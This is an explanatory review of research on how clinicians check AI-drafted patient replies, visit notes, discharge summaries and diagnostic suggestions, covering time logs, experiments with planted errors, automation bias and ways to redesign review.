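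Some claims are also more likely to be wrong than others, which an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose the 12 claims still contain 0.24 errors on average, but two of them, the dose and the laboratory value behind it, each have an 11.5% chance of being wrong, while the other ten each have a 0.1% chance. Checking just those two takes 4 minutes, including reading, and leaves 0.056 errors on average. Checking all 12 takes 19 minutes and leaves only slightly fewer. If the physician misjudges which claims are risky and checks two of the other ten, the 4 minutes of work removes almost none of the expected errors.

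Cao applies a similar rule to whole institutions, arguing that reviewers stop inspecting work once their ability to detect a problem, multiplied by what is at stake, falls below the cost of inspection. Cao puts clinical medicine among the fields where verification remains intact, because the danger to patients keeps the stakes high. The evidence is that several published systems for discharge summaries and emergency notes include review by a clinician. That doesn't show how closely the clinicians read, and the Romanian users surveyed by Stoiacovici and colleagues said they did not check every output line by line.

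### Do people skip checks because they cost too much?

The idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer comes largely from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Overreliance here means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce it, and many researchers blamed ingrained mental biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between working through the task and just accepting the answer. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to use it.

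They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, as the theory predicts. In some conditions the AI also highlighted its proposed path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where tracing a path unaided takes the most work. It made no difference in the easy mazes, as expected, or in the medium ones, where the researchers had predicted a benefit.

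Participants accepted more wrong answers when the AI wrote out the path through the maze as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the path, and the list was no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the path changed color after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last study, participants gave up more pay for explanations that were easier to read or came with harder mazes.

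The results fit the formula above well, with c as the effort that people respond to. They suggest that a link to the exact line of a laboratory report would prompt more checking than a paragraph of medical reasoning. But the task was a maze, which has one right exit and poses no risk of harm. The participants were not clinicians, and following the explanations always revealed the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to high-stakes work or to generated text.

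A larger experiment supports the part about effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 participants review suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions taken from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions. A clinician who has to retype a paragraph after rejecting it faces the same incentive. The part about benefits had weaker support, since bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitude toward AI was the strongest predictor of performance. Skeptics caught more errors than enthusiasts, which a pure calculation of effort does not explain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites this experiment and says the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

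Time spent on checking also depends on how certain the AI appears to be. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 laypeople judge 30 statements each as true or false while seeing an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. Participants spent 46.8 seconds per statement on average, and about 40% less when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when its estimate was most uncertain. They had a reliable probability for each claim, which readers of most clinical drafts lack, and they used it to decide where to spend their time.

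Even so, they overrode some of the AI's confident predictions because they trusted their own judgment too much, and they would have been right more often by accepting those predictions. This complicates the argument in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruiters, that a better algorithm can produce worse joint results because people stop making an effort. Agarwal and colleagues also found a drop in effort, but it was too small to cancel the benefit of better information.

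People do not always use available checks well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. Some still accepted answers without checking them, and others checked an answer by asking the chatbot that had given it. Asking again is quick, so c is low, but the chatbot may repeat its mistake, in which case d is also low.

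## Time measured in practice

Studies of the time AI saves clinicians rely on three kinds of evidence. Logged time comes from the timestamps that records software stores when someone opens a message, starts a reply or saves a note. Self-reported time comes from surveys and diaries. The third kind is the amount of editing, found by comparing a draft with the final text, which doesn't measure time. None of these separates checking from other work. For example, a log can show that a physician had a note open for two minutes, but not whether they compared the doses with the medication list.

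### Replies to patients

The early studies date from 2023, when Epic began to build AI drafts into its records software. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks before they received drafts and five weeks after. When clinicians had a draft, they started their reply from it 20% of the time. The average time from opening a message to sending the reply was 260 seconds before and 268 seconds after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the 73 clinicians who answered surveys both before and after reported less exhaustion and a lower mental load, which fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale.

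The study had no control group. Clinicians also ignored most of the drafts, so an average over all replies could fail to show time saved on the few drafts they used.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, had a better comparison. Of 52 physicians who volunteered at the University of California San Diego, a random half received drafts at once and the rest three weeks later, while 70 colleagues in the same departments received none. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by about 6%, which could be due to chance. In the group that started first, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31.

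An AI draft can add reading without saving much writing. In one published example, a patient wrote that a knee had improved and an elbow hurt, and the draft said an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and replaced the rest, explaining that an x-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that the patient should be examined first.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. They separated replies that kept at least a tenth of the AI draft's wording from those that kept less.

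| Median per reply | Blank reply | Draft opened, under 10% match | Draft opened, 10% match or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Time before starting the reply | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Time writing or editing | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total time | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |
| Length of the reply sent | 34 words | 37 words | 54 words |

Clinicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank reply, but 19 seconds more reading, so the total time was practically the same. These were the favorable cases, because clinicians chose which drafts to use, and only a quarter of all replies were built on drafts. Those replies were about 60% longer, so clinicians produced more text in the same time. The study didn't ask patients about the replies, so it is unknown whether the extra text helped them.

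The extra 19 seconds also suggest that clinicians did little checking before they began to edit. The median draft in this group had 53 words, which take about 13 seconds to read at a typical 240 words a minute. That leaves roughly 6 seconds for everything else. The comparison is rough, because the messages differed between groups and clinicians may have looked things up while editing. The researchers also excluded replies with more than 10 minutes of reading or 6 minutes of writing, about 4% in each case, because they assumed the clinician had been interrupted. Some of these exclusions may have removed real checking, since 12 minutes spent checking a draft against the record looks the same in the log as a 12-minute break.

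Later work has not changed the overall result much. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published from 2023 to 2025 on AI drafts. In the pilots with real messages, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Logged time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work.

### How much editing a draft needs

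The largest recent study of message drafts estimated how much clinicians would edit them instead of measuring the time they took. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations between clinicians and 10,105 patients of a rural health system linked to Dartmouth College. The researchers used nearly all of these to train models and ran their tests on 700 messages. They tested the well-known commercial models on only 100 of those messages, which were partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy.

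Clinicians in these tests wrote their own replies and did not edit the AI drafts. A language model then compared each draft with the clinician's reply to the same message. Content that appeared only in the clinician's reply counted as an addition, and content that appeared only in the draft counted as a deletion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with instructions that described eight themes of good replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and advice on what to do if things get worse. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The harmonic mean of such shares, an average that stays close to the lower one, gives a score of 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

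The paper uses the same eight themes for every clinician and recommends adapting drafts to individuals in later work. Dartmouth's own account of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, nevertheless says that adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate can reduce editing by 26%. That figure is relative to having no draft at all, so it does not measure the effect of adaptation. Gemini already scored 0.23 without the themes, and another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did worse with them (0.22) than without (0.25). Smaller models that a hospital can run on its own computers gained more, from 0.16 to 0.20 on average with the most elaborate training.

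The score also weights deletions and additions equally, although deleting an unneeded sentence is usually quicker than writing a missing one. It may therefore understate the time that a long but thorough draft saves.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24, so by this measure the best AI drafts needed about as much editing as a colleague's reply. Many of the counted edits are matters of preference, because clinicians differ in what they choose to tell a patient. A busy clinician would probably leave an acceptable sentence alone.

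Other edits are only one line long but take a lot of thought. Dartmouth describes a message from a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes in diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while unadapted models did so in 2%. A clinician reviewing such a draft has to think of the missing question without a prompt, and a count of changed sentences doesn't measure that work.

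Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content, and that editing 75% may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. The study did not test these thresholds. Taken at face value, the best score leaves about 74% of the editing to do, close to the level at which Burdick thinks a draft may take more time than it saves. He also reports his colleagues' impression that drafts save about 25% of their time on short messages. The Dartmouth team leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

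### Visit notes

Ambient scribes have better results than message drafts, although the savings are modest. The largest study followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record and 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, relative to the change among clinicians who did not adopt one. The logged total should already include any checking clinicians did inside the record, so 13.4 minutes is closer to a net saving than a count of typing time would be, but it would miss any time they spent reading drafts in a separate scribe app.

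The same study found no significant reduction in after-hours record work. The HealthManagement opinion piece interprets this as a sign that checking absorbs much of the time saved. That may be part of the explanation, but only 32% of adopters used the scribe for more than half of their visits, and the notes they finished in the evening may have been those they wrote without it.

Other studies do report less after-hours work. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, 263 clinicians in six health systems spent less time documenting after hours after using a scribe for 30 days. Burnout among those in ambulatory clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the scribe's effect from that of a lighter month or the novelty of a new tool.

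Randomized evidence is scarcer. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of the technology and describes one pragmatic trial, which compared two commercial scribes with usual care under everyday conditions. Time spent on notes changed only modestly, and only one product did better than usual care. The description fits a trial of 238 outpatient physicians by Lukac and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. HealthManagement reports that adoption in that trial was only 29% to 34%. Low use shrinks the measured effect. If a scribe saves three minutes per note but physicians use it in a third of their visits, the average saving over all visits is one minute.

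*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* avoids this dilution by comparing individual encounters. Physicians used a scribe in 1,881 of 10,344 encounters and spent 73 seconds (28%) less on documentation per encounter when they did. The estimate adjusts for how sick and how complicated the patients were and which physician saw them. But the scribe was not assigned at random, and physicians may have saved it for conversations that suited it.

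Clinicians tend to think they save more time than the logs show. Frequent users in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes according to the logs, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants reported saving hours per week outside clinic time alone. The survey included everyone, while the log analysis included only the 57% who used the scribe often. Infrequent users would be expected to save less, so including them makes the gap harder to explain. HealthManagement cites another 2026 study in which clinicians also perceived larger savings than were objectively measured.

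Few studies measure how long clinicians take to edit a draft note. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note, with differences between products. At 20 visits a day, that would be 90 minutes of editing. Editing a draft could still be well worthwhile for a physician who needs ten minutes to write a note, but barely worthwhile for one who needs five.

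The time an AI scribe appears to save depends on what counts as documentation. For *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation study in Toronto, Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026) filmed nine primary care physicians, each in four visits with actors playing patients, two with a scribe and two without. Scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%, but the researchers counted only typing, handwriting and pasting, not reading the scribe's note.

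| Average per visit | Without scribe | With scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Typing during the conversation | 194 s | none |
| Typing after the conversation | 135 s | 99 s |
| All time from the end of the conversation to the finished note | 155 s | 209 s |
| Whole encounter | 923 s | 861 s |

With the scribe, physicians no longer typed while the patient talked, which many would consider the main benefit. The encounter was shorter, but physicians then took 54 seconds longer to finish the note, for a total of 209 seconds. They spent about 99 of those seconds typing and 29 waiting for the software, which leaves roughly 80 for reading, scrolling and copying. Neither the shorter encounter nor the longer finishing time was statistically significant, and nine physicians are too few to establish either difference. The scribe visit also came second in every pair, so practice may have improved its results.

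### Discharge papers and patient leaflets

The Kyoto trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, is unusual because it measured time and quality together. Seventeen physicians in an eye department wrote a discharge summary and then a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from scratch using the same templates.

Without drafts, a summary took about seven and a half minutes and a referral just under three. The group with drafts took 59 seconds less per summary and 53 seconds more per referral, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plausible range for summaries runs from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost, so drafts could save a useful amount of time or lose a little.

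The researchers suggest that referrals vary more in style, so physicians had to rework text that came from a rigid template. The order of tasks may also matter. Physicians always wrote the referral second, when they already knew the case, and could do it unaided in under three minutes. A draft could therefore save them little time, and they still had to read it.

Eye specialists who did not know how each document had been written scored the edited drafts highest. On a ten-point scale, edited summaries averaged 7.8, those physicians wrote unaided averaged 6.9, and unedited drafts averaged 6.0. Referrals followed a similar pattern. Editing evidently improved the drafts, so the time physicians spent on it reflects real work. However, only one specialist rated each case, and the drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025.

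A Chinese study of patient leaflets reports a much larger saving. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* (Han, Shi and Dai, 2026), two specialists rewrote 15 texts about jaw joint disorders and also revised Claude Opus 4.6's versions of the same texts. Rewriting took 18.5 minutes per text and revising the AI drafts took 5.1, a reduction of 72%. Revision raised the drafts' accuracy from 3.23 to 4.49 on a five-point scale, about the same as the specialists' own texts (4.48).

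The times come from the specialists' own logs, and the paper reports the 72% as an estimate. The same two people did both tasks on the same 15 topics, so what they learned in one may have sped up the other. The leaflets also contained general advice that the specialists knew by heart. The specialists had no patient records or laboratory values to check against, so they avoided the most laborious steps of checking a clinical note.

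### Why the results differ

The difference between tasks comes partly from how long the clinician would have taken without AI. In the Dutch hospital, writing a reply from scratch took a median of 88 seconds. A draft that needed no editing could save at most that much, minus the time to read it. Visit notes and leaflets take several minutes to write, so AI could save more time on them.

Longer drafts take longer to finish. Among the Dutch replies that kept part of the draft, the median total time was 117 seconds for the shortest drafts and 198 for the longest. O'Kane and colleagues note that several scribe studies with shorter writing times also found longer notes, in which clinicians had typed a smaller share of the text. The next clinician to open the record may therefore need more time to read it, offsetting some of the time the author saved, and a log of the author's time doesn't include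 that extra reading.

Verification time also depends on whether the reviewer saw the patient. A physician reading a scribe's note has just had the conversation and can check much of the note from memory. The same physician answering a portal message may not have seen the patient for months, and has to look up any test result or dose the draft mentions in the record. This probably explains part of scribes' advantage over message drafts, although no study here tested it directly. The advantage disappears when the physician reviews notes at the end of the day or signs a summary of a hospital stay that colleagues managed.

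The amount a checker has to look up varies just as much. The Kyoto physicians worked from six tidy simulated records, each about one eye problem. The record of a patient with four chronic diseases can hold years of notes from a dozen departments, and checking a summary of it for omissions could take longer than any of the times reported above.

Most of the studies also do not establish whether the clinicians reviewed the whole draft or skimmed it, so a short review time can mean a good draft or a skipped check. In the previous section's model, a physician who makes three checks on a draft logs 5.5 minutes whether it contains three claims or twelve, but in the longer draft nine claims go unchecked.

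Measuring the errors that remain would help tell these apart. The studies at Stanford, San Diego and the Dutch hospital timed replies without counting the errors in them. The Kyoto researchers found two earlier studies of AI drafts, one of discharge summaries and one of supervisory notes, that timed the whole process including the clinician's edits. Both reported time savings but didn't assess the quality of the edited documents. Similarly, a hospital whose review times fall after a software update can't tell from its logs whether the drafts improved or the clinicians stopped checking them.

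## Which errors clinicians miss when they review AI output

In experiments, researchers can measure missed errors, which time logs don't record, by planting errors in the AI output and counting how many remain after the clinician's review.

A clinician can sign off on an error because they never looked at the claim, looked but didn't notice the problem, or noticed it and left it. In the apixaban example, one physician signs the answer unread. Another finds the creatinine of 1.4 in the record and sees nothing wrong. A third sees the newer result of 1.6 but keeps the full dose, perhaps because the answer was worded confidently. The patient gets the wrong dose in every case, but the remedies differ. More time might help the first physician, but it would do little for someone who has seen the right number and doesn't trust their own judgment. Most experiments record only the final answer, so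 they can't fully separate these failures.

### Why careful readers still miss errors

In the *JAMA* commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that clinicians' vigilance is too unreliable to keep AI safe, because people are prone to error even when their task is to catch errors. They therefore propose designing AI systems to support clinicians' vigilance instead of taking it for granted. They did not test their argument in an experiment, but older research on automation gives several reasons to believe it.

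One reason clinicians miss errors is complacency, since attention fades when errors are rare. AHRQ calls this a vigilance decrement. Participants in an interview study, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, worried that AI would create more monitoring work, such as cross-checking every area an AI system had highlighted on a chest x-ray. The study calls this need for constant close human attention a "vigilance dependency".

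Review can work well when errors stand out. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word is often easy to notice because it makes the sentence nonsensical, but a language model's fluent errors rarely stand out in this way. Polished, confident text probably increases automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

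A first answer also affects what the reader thinks of next. AHRQ describes functional fixedness, in which a plausible diagnosis makes it harder to think of others, and confirmation bias, in which people look less closely at a suggestion that matches what they already suspected. For both reasons, a physician who expects a stomach bug and then reads a draft that suggests one is less likely to think of diabetes.

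Time pressure and the effort of checking also contribute to missed errors, but physicians in experiments have missed errors even when they had several minutes for each case.

### Message drafts with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The physicians had to edit each draft and "send" it, though no real patient would receive it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

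- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that did not recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment. Its early symptoms include vomiting and stomach pain, so the draft was plausible.

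In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four. Only five flagged the problem in the ketoacidosis reply. Raj Ratwani, the study's senior author, has given a miss rate of 75%, which matches the ketoacidosis reply but is higher than the average. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, he says the study was not meant to catch physicians out, because people in general are "not very good at these vigilance-type tasks".

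Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unchanged, and the study doesn't show whether they had read them closely. But at least 65% missed each error, so at least one physician in five edited the draft but left the error in. These physicians had clearly read at least part of the reply. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of checking would record their failed reviews as successful.

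The physicians also did not realize how badly their review had gone. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply with an error, at least 14 had sent a flawed reply and still considered the drafts safe.

Review failed to catch most of these errors, but the study had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so it is unclear how many of them the physicians would have made anyway. A physician working alone would not have copied the typo, but might well have overlooked the ketoacidosis, since the clues were in the message and not in the draft.

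### Wrong suggestions in diagnosis

A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output.

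Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. They could consult their usual references and suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the physicians received the model's suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases' suggestions. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, rating the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

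| Result | Unchanged suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages probably understate how much a wrong suggestion harms the performance of the physician who reads it. Half of the cases in the second group came with sound advice, so if the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so the averages also include physicians who never saw the wrong suggestions.

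The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so they had some time to question the advice. The course did not prevent the loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether it did. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested whether signals of the model's confidence help.

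The trial's title attributes the loss to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result resembles the known effect of wrong information from any source. The physicians might have done just as badly if the same wrong diagnosis had come from a colleague or a referral letter.

The trial can't settle this question, because every suggestion came from the same AI model. A better test would give two groups of physicians the same wrong diagnosis in the same words, but tell one group it came from an AI system and the other it came from a senior colleague. If physicians accepted it more often from the AI system, that would be evidence of a bias specific to machine advice. If they accepted it equally often from both, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. A third group, given no advice, would show how much the wrong diagnosis lowered physicians' scores.

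The harm to the patient is the same under either interpretation, but the remedies differ. A course on the weaknesses of AI might correct excessive trust in machines. It would do less to correct a general tendency to accept plausible information, which physicians also need to guard against when they read a colleague's notes.

Older research supports the idea that wrong advice can leave physicians worse off than no advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 study of electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Compared with reading them unaided, physicians were more accurate when the computer's advice was correct and far less accurate when it was wrong. In a 2004 study of mammograms, experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. These systems were much simpler and did not write persuasive paragraphs, so fluent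 text can't be the only reason physicians accept wrong advice.

Experience helps clinicians catch AI errors, but experienced clinicians still miss some. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

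| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a department that checked only overall accuracy with a good system might not notice how much its junior readers depended on the system.

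### Does it help to form a view first?

If the problem is that clinicians see the AI's answer first, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own answer beforehand. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested it on 48 participants in Germany, who classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

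The researchers told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its suggestions by hand to imitate a system that was breaking down. The suggestions were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third, and none of the last. Half the participants saw the suggestion before they heard the recording. The other half listened and classified first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

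Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Classifying before seeing the suggestion did not help. In the last block, participants who did so were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two possible answers, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. Anyone who had realized that the system was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of each suggestion.

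In the group that classified first, the researchers recorded answers before and after each suggestion. The accuracy of the first answers did not decline significantly over the experiment, even in the last block, so participants often had the right answer and switched when a suggestion contradicted it. They knew about the disagreement because they had just entered the opposite answer, so their error was closer to noticing a problem and leaving it than to missing it. Classifying first made the conflict visible, but participants still had to decide which answer to trust.

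Participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell during the experiment, although those answers did not become less accurate. It fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgment. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

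In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an additional clue that something was wrong. They say they can't tell how much of the decline came from the mismatched pictures and how much from the wrong suggestions. But participants who classified first gave their initial answers with the same mismatched pictures and did no worse than before, so the suggestions more likely caused the switching. The 13-point gap between the groups is less certain, because it ran against the researchers' prediction and each group had only 24 people. It is better evidence that the technique failed to help than that it does harm.

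The participants were also less experienced than the word "physicians" in the paper suggests. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were residents, and 11 were experienced physicians. Unlike in the mammogram study, experience made no difference to the results, but a group of 11 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from experience. Participants also judged one sound at a time, without a patient to examine or a history to read.

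Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants met neither standard consistently. In the first block they scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, so their review made the results worse. In the other three blocks they did better than the failing system but worse than participants who worked unaided.

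Outside a laboratory, clinicians have further reasons to accept AI output they believe is wrong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an AI tool that marks a cyst on a thyroid scan as highly suspicious for cancer, although the endocrinologist can see that the cyst is harmless. If the endocrinologist accepts the tool's verdict, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. To overrule it, the endocrinologist must document the decision, explain it to the patient, and justify skipping the biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the endocrinologist is also liable for the delay. A physician may therefore recognize the error and order the biopsy anyway.

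### How planted errors differ from real ones

Researchers have to plant many errors to get a result from a small number of participants, so the AI output in these experiments was wrong more often than a useful clinical tool should be.

| Task | Participants who received wrong output | Share of output that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Message drafts | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Diagnostic cases | 22 physicians | 3 of 6 (50%) |
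| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Heart sounds | 48 students and physicians | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Clinicians encounter fewer errors in everyday use than in these experiments, so if attention fades when errors are rare, they may miss an even larger share in practice. Other differences could have the opposite effect. Participants knew that no patient would be hurt, which may have made them less careful. In a real clinic, the physician may also know the patient, and a nurse, pharmacist or parent may notice what the physician missed. No study here measured the net effect of these differences.

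The errors may also be unrepresentative. Researchers plant clear errors that an expert should be able to spot, while a model's own errors include borderline judgments that experts would argue about. The drafts and suggestions also came from models that are now at least a year old. Newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so the errors that remain could be harder to find. The models' age matters less for the miss rates than it would for an accuracy test, because these experiments measured how people responded to output that was already wrong.

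### How often clinicians say they check

The experiments provide little evidence of how often clinicians don't check AI output at all, because the participants knew that someone would examine their answers. The best evidence on this is the Romanian survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, in which regular users of generative AI reported checking an average of 70% of outputs line by line. They used it mostly for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries. The clinicians who act on these documents often haven't seen the patient during the hospital stay, so they are poorly placed to catch errors the author missed.

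The users skipped checks even though they had limited trust in the software. Their average trust in its accuracy was 44 on a 100-point scale, and 73% were concerned about factual errors, about the same as among non-users. They also estimated that the software saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day, which gives them a reason to accept some risk.

Users who had encountered a clinically relevant error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not. Seeing an error may make people more careful, but the difference could also arise because people who check more find more errors. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

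The survey doesn't show whether the unchecked 30% reflects good judgment or complacency. Stoiacovici and colleagues note that experienced users may concentrate on the tasks and passages where they expect errors and skim the rest. A physician who reads every medication list and skims a translated cover letter would report incomplete checking but might still catch most of the important errors. The survey also didn't establish that any unchecked text entered a patient's record unchanged.

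The 70% is an average over people rather than documents, so if the heaviest users check the smallest share of their output, someone has read fewer than 70% of all documents line by line. The physicians who edited the flawed message drafts but left the errors in could also have truthfully counted those drafts as checked.

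## Redesigning the clinician's review

Clinicians in these experiments missed errors even when they had time to look for them, so telling them to read more carefully is unlikely to be enough. Developers can also change the review itself by putting evidence next to each claim, having the AI interview the patient before a physician approves the result, or letting the clinician do the work while the AI comments on it. Only the second approach has reduced physicians' time in a study, and that result depends on a loose comparison.

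### Evidence next to each claim

A clinician who doubts a sentence in an ordinary draft has to leave the draft, find the right document and search it. Software can do much of this in advance by quoting the drug label under a dose, linking a laboratory value to the dated result, or plotting blood pressure readings beside the sentence about them. In the earlier model of a 12-claim answer, checking everything took 19 minutes because each check took 1.5 minutes. If the evidence were already on the screen and a check took 15 seconds, the total would fall to about 4 minutes, less than the 10 minutes needed to write the answer unaided.

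Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld give a general reason to expect a benefit. In their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), they try to explain why AI explanations failed to improve people's decisions in many experiments. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that describing the model's reasoning doesn't by itself make this possible. The highlighted path in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues does let people verify the answer, because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld also argue that most decisions can't be verified so easily, whatever explanation the software gives.

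The apixaban answer has parts of both kinds. The physician can confirm the dose rule from a quotation of the label. The patient's creatinine is also easy to check, but a link to the outdated 1.4 could wrongly reassure the physician. To expose the error, the software would have to search the record again and show the newest result, 1.6, with its date.

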